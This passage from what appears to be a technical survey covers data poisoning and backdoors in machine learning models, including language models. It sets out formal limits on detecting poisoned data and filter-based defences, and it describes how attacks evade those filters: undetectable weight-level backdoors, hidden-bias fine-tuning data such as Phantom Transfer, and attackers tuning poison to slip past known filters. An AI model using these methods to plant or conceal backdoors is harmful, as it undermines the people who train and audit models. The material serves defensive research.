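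Expert reports are a better second source, but they arrive late. Only about 11% of the samples in *AndroTruth* appeared in a public report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. Experts also sometimes disagree. Kaspersky and IBM gave one sample different names, and Bai and colleagues left it out because they couldn't tell which was right. Many of the reports come from antivirus companies, so they aren't fully independent of the engines.

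Waiting corrects mistakes that the companies discover themselves. *EMBER2024* checks the verdicts again at least 90 days after a file first appears, and found 6,315 malicious files that every engine had missed at first. A dataset built on the first day would have labelled these files benign. Waiting is less likely to help when an engine has correctly recognised a piece of malware in an otherwise harmless app, because the company may see no error to correct. It also makes the detector learn about new malware months late.

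*EMBER2024* also drops near-duplicates, which could weaken both attacks because they rely on near-copies of their target. However, it compares only files from the same week, so near-copies that arrive in different weeks can all enter the training set. This matters for AndroVenom, which needed as few as five near-copies. Yang, Wang and colleagues didn't test their attack against duplicate filtering, repeated scans or manual review.

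People can notice things that antivirus engines miss, but they can examine only a small share of the files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, describes experiments in which analysts could usually check 500 files a month. For one collection of Windows programs, that was about 8% of a month's 6,212 files. A second model selected the files least like the training data for analysts to check. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means that poisoned files that look normal are less likely to be checked.

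Those experiments also assumed that people had labelled every new training example correctly. Clean-label backdoors could still get in, though adding more poisoned files sometimes weakened the attack. The second model began to treat files with the trigger as unusual, so the attacker's malware ended up among the files that analysts would check.

For known Android apps, the developer's digital signature is an easier source of independent evidence, because altering an app invalidates its signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate apps based on the originals. If an app closely resembles TikTok but lacks its developer's signature, a dataset builder could set it aside instead of treating 13 engines' verdicts as evidence about TikTok. This would protect well-known developers better than unknown ones and would do little about malware altered to look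 harmless.

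## Whether poisoned data can be recognised in principle

Malware scanners miss most poisoned data because they look for harmful code. Several proofs suggest that even a purpose-built tool could not, in general, reliably detect whether a dataset has been poisoned. But a similar proof exists for computer viruses, and antivirus products are still useful, so the practical importance of each proof depends on its assumptions.

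### Cohen's proof about computer viruses

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no detector can recognise every virus without making a mistake.

Suppose a detector, D, could always tell whether a program is a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D classifies it as harmless, the program infects other programs, and D is wrong again. An error-free detector therefore can't exist, however it works and however much computing power it has.

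Antivirus companies can accept this because they don't need an error-free detector. A product that flagged Cohen's contradictory program would at worst raise a false alarm about a program no honest developer would ship. Cohen also pointed out that a suitable check can detect any particular virus. In his example, a virus marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line, and a very short program can refuse to run such files. An attacker who knows about the check can change the mark to 123456, and the defender then has to update the check.

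He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses, which is roughly what scanners do today. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) also argues that virus detection isn't hopeless just because it is impossible to do perfectly.

An impossibility proof for poisoned data therefore wouldn't make checking data pointless. But whether a program infects others is a fact about the program, even if no method can always find it out, while a table may not contain the information needed to tell whether somebody has poisoned it. With the eight payments, poisoning and an honest correction produced the same file, so no detector could have distinguished them by examining the file alone.

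Cohen noticed a milder version of this problem in programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, yet developers use such compilers for legitimate work. A behaviour-based detector therefore needs some way to distinguish legitimate use.

### A trigger is a feature like any other

Khaddaj and colleagues make a related argument about backdoors. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. A backdoor trigger is also a feature by this definition, since a picture either contains it or doesn't. In training, the model learns to associate the property with a certain label, whether it was in the original picture or an attacker added it.

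To demonstrate this, they planted a backdoor triggered by hats. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". All the altered training pictures still showed cats, and real photographs sometimes show cats wearing hats.

A second dataset could contain exactly the same pictures because the photographers really had put hats on their cats. A model trained on it would have the same weakness, although nobody had attacked it. A detector that uses only the pictures and labels has to classify both datasets the same way, so if it catches the attack on the first, it raises a false alarm on the second.

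The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so a careful reviewer might have noticed the editing. Khaddaj and colleagues expect that better editing or an image generator could remove that clue. An attacker could presumably also avoid editing altogether by collecting real photographs of cats in hats.

Honest data can also contain triggers. A tennis ball in a picture makes ImageNet models answer "tennis ball", and earlier research found that deer antlers work the same way in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. A detector that flagged everything able to act as a trigger would flag these honest pictures too.

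Earlier statisticians who studied corrupted data had an easier task, because they could assume that clean measurements followed a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and treat values far outside it as suspicious. Nobody has a comparably exact description of what photographs look like.

It follows that every defence against backdoors relies on some assumption about the clean data or the attack, even if its designers don't state it. Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by their assumptions and gave a way for each to fail:

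| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal description | The attacker knows the defence and designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker uses suitable clean-label poisoning |
| The features a model needs each occur in more examples than the attacker can poison | Many useful features are rare, so the defence can guarantee protection only against small attacks |

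It doesn't follow that every defence fails. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label on examples with feature $\phi$, when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

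A model trained on no poisoned examples should rarely give the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger, while one trained on all $p$ of them should usually give it, or the attack has failed. The trigger's strength must therefore be large at some number of poisoned examples between 0 and $p$. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a weak trigger works poorly as a backdoor.

The team tested this assumption on eight attacks against CIFAR-10 models. Before the defence, the models correctly classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of pictures containing the trigger. The team then removed the tenth of the training data with the most suspicious scores (a fifth in one case) and retrained the models. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

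These are good results, but each attack required training 100,000 models. In one case the assumption also failed at first, because there was so much poison that one more example made no difference. The researchers solved this by training on smaller samples of the data. They noticed the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

### What a universal detector would need

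*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the informal argument about hats. Clean records come from a probability distribution $P_0$ and poisoned ones from another, $P_b$. With a probability of one half, an attacker has replaced a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ records with poisoned ones. The detector has to decide whether this has happened, and guessing would be wrong half the time.

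A detector is *universal* if its error rate stays below a fixed limit $\alpha$ for every permitted pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$. It therefore has to withstand attackers who have studied it and designed their poison to fool it.

Pichler and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They require a distance of at least $1-\beta$ between the clean and poisoned distributions. In their examples $\beta$ is 0.001, so clean and poisoned records hardly overlap and seem easy to tell apart.

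Even so, if there are infinitely many possible records, no universal detector does better than guessing. If the number of possible records is finite, call it $|\mathcal{X}|$ (the *alphabet size*), a universal detector needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

records. This bound applies even to a detector that has the whole dataset and knows $P_0$ exactly, so collecting more clean examples for comparison doesn't help.

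Suppose, for example, that clean records are spread evenly over all possible records, and an attacker replaces the whole dataset with records drawn from a secret thousandth of them. Any of these records could also occur in clean data, so the only clue is that the attacker's records start to repeat sooner, because they come from a smaller pool. Repeats become likely only when the number of records approaches the square root of the pool's size, $\beta|\mathcal{X}|$, for the same reason that it takes about 23 people before two probably share a birthday.

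For an error rate of 10%, the bound is a few dozen records for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It is at least $10^5$ for a table of heart patients and $10^9$ for the Adult table. For CIFAR-10, it is at least $10^{3697}$ pictures, more than anyone could collect.

The figure of $10^{3697}$ pictures is based on every possible arrangement of pixels, and almost all of these look like random noise. The theorem also allows clean data to follow any pattern, whereas real photographs have a lot in common. Finding a particular attack on photographs therefore doesn't necessarily take that many pictures. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector needs built-in knowledge of the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the hats.

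In a small demonstration, a detector reduced each record to a single number and tested whether these numbers had the spread expected of clean data. An attacker who knew the formula poisoned about half of 150 records, flipping their labels and shifting their features so that the spread stayed the same. The poison moved the classifier's boundary, but the test found nothing unusual. A different formula might have caught this attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to that one.

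The theorem has an exception for very small alphabets. A detector with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ exists whenever the dataset is large enough, namely when

$$N > \frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a bank reduces every payment to a suspicion score from 0 to 9 and a label, giving 20 possible records. For a 10% error rate and the same $\beta$ as before, about 120,000 payments would be enough to detect the poisoning if a tenth of them were poisoned, or about 12 million if 1% were. The detector could count how often each of the 20 records occurs and compare the counts with those expected in clean data.

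This would be less useful than it sounds. The bank would have to know the clean proportions, which shift as customers and fraudsters change their habits. Reducing the payments to 20 counts would also discard everything else about them. An insider could swap the labels of a fraud at one shop and a genuine payment with the same score at another without changing any of the counts. After enough swaps, the model might learn to trust the first shop.

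### Backdoors hidden by whoever builds the model

Other proofs concern attackers who control training or the finished weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another firm to train a model for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

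Their first method works for any model and relies on digital signatures. The firm adds a check that changes the model's answer if unimportant details of the application contain a digital signature made with the secret key. If the bank can only send in applications and read the answers, it has no practical way to find even one application that the model treats differently because of the backdoor. This guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can read the model's internals, where it might notice the check.

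The second method withstands that too, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The firm trains on the agreed data as promised but draws those numbers from a rigged distribution. To tell the rigged model from an honestly trained one, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

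The training data in this second method is clean, so an inspector could correctly find no poison in it and the model would still have a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that attackers who poisoned the data would probably not hide a backdoor this well, because statistical defences can find traces of the poison. They base this expectation on existing defences and don't prove it.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to networks that their developer has scrambled to protect trade secrets or private data. The attacker again builds the model, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

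A more practical attack, from May 2026, alters ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, assume an attacker who can change a model's weights at will before sharing it. The attacker picks some columns of weights in the model's final layers and changes each column $w$ to

$$\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s.$$

Here $s$ is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, $\xi$ is a random number that sets the size of the change, and $\eta$ is random noise that hides $s$. A picture with the trigger produces a strong signal along $s$, and the altered weights carry that signal forward to the class the attacker wants.

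For comparison, the researchers made clean models by adding only the noise $\eta$, which barely changed the models' answers. They proved that telling these models from the attacked ones is at least as hard as *Sparse PCA*, the statistical problem of determining whether data varies unusually along some hidden direction with few non-zero entries. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves Sparse PCA in the parameter range the attack uses.

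On CIFAR-10, networks assigned between 93.5% and 99.6% of pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The proof describes what happens as networks become very wide, and the results on real networks are less clear-cut. One backdoored network, a ResNet-18, classified 78.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 86.8% for its clean counterpart. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well have noticed the drop without a backdoor detector. The vision transformer (a newer type of network) lost only 0.2 percentage points, so an accuracy test would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

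*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that attackers who control only the data face a trade-off: adding more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. An attacker who could edit the model's weights was able to make a backdoor both hard to detect and hard to remove. The paper's defences stopped all the poisoning attacks tested on CIFAR-10, with at most a 2% loss of accuracy, and needed trusted images amounting to only 1% of the dataset.

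"Detect" here means examining the trained model with the help of trusted pictures, so the experiments don't show that anyone could have found the poison by looking through the dataset.

### Backdoors taught only through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection through poisoned data alone if the secret enters training only through labels.

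The secret is a rule $V$, where $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it isn't. The rule may pick out a single word, a writing style or something more complicated. If many different inputs satisfy it, a defender can't feasibly block them one at a time, so they would like to reconstruct the rule.

The proof is short:

1. The attacker labels $m$ inputs according to $V$ and trains a model on this sample, $S$. In practice, the label is the malicious response for triggers and a normal response for other inputs.
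2. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the malicious response to nearly all triggers and to hardly any other inputs.
3. Anyone can then test whether $x$ is a trigger by giving it to the model and watching the response. In symbols, the test is $h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$, where $B$ is 1 if the malicious response appears and 0 otherwise.
4. Training has therefore learned the rule $V$ from $m$ labelled examples.
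5. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect an equally good copy of the rule.

For instance, if the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and responds to 3% of other inputs, the test in step 3 is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The argument also implies that if no efficient method can learn a rule from labelled examples, no efficient attacker can plant it through labels. A secret key doesn't help, because the attacker can influence the model's weights only through the labels.

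Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers below 1,024. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who received the same number of labelled examples reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy.

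A harder rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but did no better than guessing on new lists, and neither did the defender's. The first rule was secret too, and secrecy alone didn't protect it. The attacker and the defender also did about equally well on three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

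The result favours defenders, but it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, and most defenders don't yet know whether their model has a backdoor. Reconstruction also requires as many labelled observations as the attacker used. These must include inputs that set off the backdoor, which an attacker can make rare. Kaneko expects defenders to get these observations from deliberate testing or from analysis after an incident.

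In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool that searches a finished model for likely triggers. The tool gave the defender good enough examples when the trigger was a few strings that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the required accuracy within 10,000 samples, even though the malicious response was already known, which made the search easier.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret rule, so it excludes many clean-label attacks, which alter features rather than labels.

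### What this means for someone with only the dataset

Based on the limits described by Khaddaj, Pichler and their colleagues, someone who can inspect a dataset but not the model can't have a test that works for every kind of data and every attack, so they need to decide what they are willing to assume. The cryptographic backdoors, by contrast, can exist without any trace in the data, so even a perfect inspection of the training data couldn't rule out a backdoor in a model that somebody else had trained.

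Kaneko's result could help an inspector indirectly, provided the organisation has kept its training data. If an incident reveals that a model downloads a script from a certain address, staff can search the training data for examples that teach this response. Those examples may supply many of the observations they need to reconstruct the trigger. The search would help a bank much less if an attacker had relabelled frauds as genuine, because most honest records are also labelled genuine.

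The limits also apply only to what can be learned from the records themselves, so a bank can still phone the cardholder to check a transaction. The proofs don't rule out catching crude poison either. If 250 documents in a corpus all turn to gibberish after the same odd phrase, a reviewer can see that something is wrong without a universal detector.

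## Protection at the data level: checking examples and limiting their influence

Filtering poisoned examples out of training data relies on an assumption about how they differ from the rest. Some filters remove examples that look unusual, while others remove those whose labels contradict the other data or that affect the trained model more than they should. Defenders can also leave the poisoned examples in and train the model in a way that limits how much a few examples can affect it.

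### Removing unusual examples

The simplest filter removes outliers. A bank could average the features of its genuine payments and of its frauds, measure how far each payment lies from the average of its own class, and drop the farthest 5% in each class. The score of a payment with features $x$ and label $y$ is then

$$s(x,y) = \|x - \mu_y\|_2,$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average for that label. The idea is that poison resembling clean data can hardly change the model, so an attacker has to put it somewhere else.

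*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) was the first systematic test of attacks planned around the filter. It used simple linear classifiers and five filters, each of which removed 5% of the examples in every class. Two measured an example's distance from the class averages. The other three measured its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, how well it followed the broad patterns in the data, and how badly a model trained on the whole dataset fitted it.

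These filters stopped all the older attacks tested, but the paper's new attacks got past them with only 3% poisoned data. The new attacks raised the error rate of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The attacks exploited two weaknesses. Some filters compare an example with its surroundings, so poisoned examples look normal if they lie close together. Filters based on class averages resist this, because poisoning 3% of the data barely moves an average. To get past them, the researchers searched for the most harmful examples that still lay within the permitted distance.

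This attacker knew more than most real attackers would, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A person might also have noticed the poison, since the fake emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to match any grammatical sentence. Still, the same filters had looked effective against the older attacks, so a filter's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it works.

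Later filters look for outliers in a model's internal description of the data. To compute *spectral signatures*, a developer trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal description $\phi(x_i)$ of each example in a class. A program then finds the direction $v$ along which these descriptions vary most and gives each example the score

$$\tau_i = \big(v \cdot (\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi)\big)^2,$$

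where $\bar\phi$ is the class average. If a trigger leaves a strong common mark on the poisoned examples, they score highest, and the developer removes them and retrains.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared this method with others on the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures. Against one clean-label attack that poisoned 5% of the data, it raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 41.9% to 85.6%. Against an attack that poisoned the same share but changed the labels, it raised accuracy only from 10.7% to 13.3%. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness of such filters to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

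Poisoned text can be even harder to pick out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on short, ordinary-looking answers that gave the models a hidden bias in favour of a target such as Ronald Reagan. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model to judge the examples. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word. But neither flagged more than 5.8% of the new poison, about the same rate as for clean data, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target.

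Spectral signatures did no better. After that filter, GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of test questions, the same as after randomly removing a tenth of the data. Having another model rewrite every answer cut the rate to 24%. When the target was the United Kingdom, however, the rate was higher after rewriting, at 52% compared with 36%.

Most of these training sets consisted entirely of poison, so an outlier filter had no clean majority for comparison. That doesn't fully explain the failure, because a backdoor version of the attack used half clean data and also survived both the fully informed judge and the rewriting. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more realistic mixture, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics exercises. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors for text and a language-model judge,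 and most configurations found no poisoned examples.

### Labels that contradict the other data

Label-error detection compares each label with the prediction of a model that has never seen it. A developer can do this in four steps:

1. Divide the data into ten parts.
2. Train a model on nine of them and let it predict the labels in the tenth.
3. Repeat this until every example has a prediction.
4. Review the examples whose labels contradict a confident prediction.

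The eight payments with suspicion scores show how this can work. In one attack, the attacker relabelled the fraud with a score of 6 as legitimate. If the bank leaves that payment out, a classifier trained on the other seven has its boundary at 5.25 and predicts fraud, which contradicts the false label. In the other attack, the attacker changed a legitimate payment's score from 4 to 9. Without that payment, the boundary is 4.75, and the prediction again contradicts the label. If the bank checks all eight payments this way, it flags only the poisoned one in each case.

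The check works here because the other seven payments are sound. If an insider instead relabelled every fraud between 220 and 300 euros as genuine, a model trained on any nine tenths of the data would learn that pattern, and its predictions would match the false labels. Clean-label poison also passes the check, because its labels are correct.

Legitimate but unusual payments, such as a customer's first large purchase abroad, will also contradict the predictions. A bank would do better to phone the customers whose payments are flagged than to delete those payments from the training data automatically, because deleting them would leave mostly easy cases for training its next model.

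A developer can check captioned pictures with a model that somebody else has trained on other data. The filter CLIPScore, for example, uses the pretrained model CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its picture. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPScore on 19 attack setups. CLIPScore removed all the poison in one attack, which used mismatched captions, but none in two others whose captions were plausible. On average, it removed 36.5% of the poisoned examples and 4.6% of the clean ones. VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between picture and text, removed 46.9% of the poison but also 23% of the clean data.

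### Examples with too much influence

Poison has to change the model to succeed, so some methods measure each example's effect on training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes the usual tool, the *influence function*, which estimates how a model's output would change if a developer added or removed one training example. It avoids retraining by using the approximation

$$I(x_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i,\theta).$$

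The rightmost gradient gives the direction in which example $x_i$ moves the parameters $\theta$. $H$, the curvature of the total training error, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains that movement. The leftmost factor gives the movement's effect on the chosen output $f$.

The method works on language models with billions of parameters, and *IF-GUIDE* uses it to find training text that makes a model's answers toxic. Developers looking for toxicity know which outputs worry them, but someone checking for poison usually doesn't know the attacker's target, and so doesn't know which $f$ to choose. Khaddaj and colleagues knew of only one earlier influence-based defence against backdoors, and it required details of the attack that a defender rarely has.

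Their own detector, which assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, avoids this problem by measuring how training examples affect one another:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example $z$, find weights $w_z$ that predict how well a model will do on $z$ from the examples in its training half $S'$. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')] \approx \mathbf{1}_{S'}^\top w_z$, which simply adds up the weights of the examples in $S'$.
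3. Search for a group of examples with large weights for one another. Poisoned examples should form such a group, because each one teaches the trigger that the others contain.
4. Start this search from 1,000 random groups for each of several group sizes, swapping members as long as that improves the total. An exact search would take too long.
5. Score each example by how often it ends up in the final groups, remove the highest-scoring tenth and retrain.

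In the attack with changed labels, where spectral signatures achieved only 13.3% accuracy on pictures with the trigger, the strongest-feature detector achieved 83.7%. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones, did slightly better, at 85.2%. But in a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the data, the rival method achieved only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature detector.

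Clean examples can reinforce one another just as strongly. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, so the detector might remove such pictures too. It would probably miss scattered label flips, which share no pattern and so don't form a group.

Few organisations can train 100,000 models to check one dataset. *SCOUT* (2025) proposes a method for text classifiers that trains only one temporary model and measures how strongly each token shifts its predictions towards a given class. The developer removes examples containing suspicious tokens, discards the temporary model and trains the final model on the remaining examples. This takes about 19% to 32% longer than a single fine-tuning run. A trigger such as a writing style would be harder to find this way because it isn't contained in any single token.

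The *TraceGuard* filter screens suspect data without training a model on it. Li and colleagues reason that a small amount of poison can succeed only if its examples reinforce one another, which tends to leave patterns in the dataset. For example, the same phrase may recur beside unrelated pictures, or a picture may resemble pictures of one thing while its caption resembles captions of another. The filter ranks examples by six measures of such patterns and removes those near the top of several rankings. It also sets how much to remove, without being given the amount of poison.

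Across the 19 setups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of the setups, the attack success rate was at most 1% after the model was trained on the remaining data.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter. In one attack, varying the wording cut the share of poison that the filter caught from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another case, changing both pictures and wording hid 99% of the poison, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%.

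In a separate test, the filter also missed the poison at all four rates tried below 5%. Those rates are far higher than the 0.00016% that was enough in the gibberish study. On datasets without poison, the filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when the sources were mixed.

### How much poison a filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poison while wrongly rejecting 1% of the good documents. The expected results are

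$$250 \times 0.01 = 2.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}999{,}750 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Two or three poisoned documents remain, and the developer loses about a million good ones. Only about one in 4,000 rejected documents is poisoned, so someone reading a sample of them might easily conclude there was no attack.

The same filter is more useful on a small dataset. If a bank has 10,000 payments and an insider has relabelled 20 of them, the filter will flag nearly all 20 along with about 100 correctly labelled ones. About one in six flagged payments is poisoned, and the list is short enough for investigators to phone every cardholder on it.

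Two or three poisoned documents would probably have no effect in a large corpus, since even 100 failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. If an attacker added 250, a filter that caught 60% would leave only 100. To get 250 past a filter that catches 99%, an attacker would have to add 25,000. Even a mediocre filter could therefore force an attacker to add many more documents.

This reasoning assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but poisoned documents that follow the same pattern tend to be caught or missed together. Suppose the filter has a 99% chance of recognising the pattern and catching all 250 documents. An average of 2.5 documents still remain, but the actual number is either 0 or 250. An attacker who can run the filter beforehand will choose a pattern that passes, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to whether the filter will stop that attack.

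A filter can also catch most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work. In one of the 19 setups, the *TraceGuard* filter removed 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that the filter had found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all the poisoned examples, the success rate fell to 1.6%.

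Adding clean data to dilute the remaining poison sometimes helps. In *Phantom Transfer*, how well an attack planted hidden preferences depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Dilution helps less against simple backdoors, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Adding clean data can sometimes make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples failed to teach a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model when to behave normally, which helps it link the backdoor behaviour to the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore be falsely reassured.

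### Training that limits influence

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) guarantees a limit on each poisoned example's influence without requiring anyone to recognise the poison. The developer splits the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes the majority vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or deleting other examples can't move it. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

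If the winning class $c$ gets $n_c$ votes and every other class $c'$ gets $n_{c'}$, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or deleted examples is at most

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 and the rival would win a tie. Then $(35-16)/2 = 9.5$, which rounds down to 9. If an attacker changes nine parts and switches all nine votes to the rival, the original winner still leads 26 to 24. Switching a tenth vote would make it 25 to 25, and the rival would win.

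Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples. It also ensures only that the poison does not change the answer, which may be wrong even without the poison.

The method lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from so little data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes after which at least half of the test pictures would still be classified correctly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, which are easier to classify than CIFAR-10's pictures.

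| Dataset | Changes covered | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | Additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Additions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |

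When the CIFAR-10 training set was split into 50 parts, each classifier learned from about 1,000 pictures and was right only 56.4% of the time on its own. The version for label flips does much better because every classifier learns from the full set of pictures and only the labels are divided. It relies on the pictures being trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who adds or alters them.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data. It doesn't protect against triggers that occur naturally in the data, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet.

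A bank could easily afford to train 50 small fraud models, but it might not have enough examples of fraud to divide among them. The week of simulated payments in the *Fraud Detection Handbook* contained 598 frauds, or about 12 for each model.

For language models, the guarantees cover far fewer poisoned examples than known attacks use. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition and vote to generated text and calculates how many training examples an attacker would need to change to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. It reports guarantees in more than 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples, whereas the gibberish attack used 250 documents and the most effective attacks on command-line agents used far more.

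To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the gibberish study among 501 models, each would get about 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. Models that small would be of little use as assistants, even with their votes combined.

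*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by training several classifiers on each example, assigned by a fixed plan. Much larger improvements may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to $N/n$. If so, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as its classifiers learn that efficiently. The most promising way to improve it would then be to train models that need fewer examples.

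### Duplicates, sources and second opinions

Removing duplicates is a simpler measure that also limits the influence an attacker can gain by submitting the same document a thousand times. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers, two distinct poisoned examples repeated often enough can do as much damage as a more varied set. They also noted that small random differences would get such copies past a filter for exact duplicates, so developers need to remove near-copies as well.

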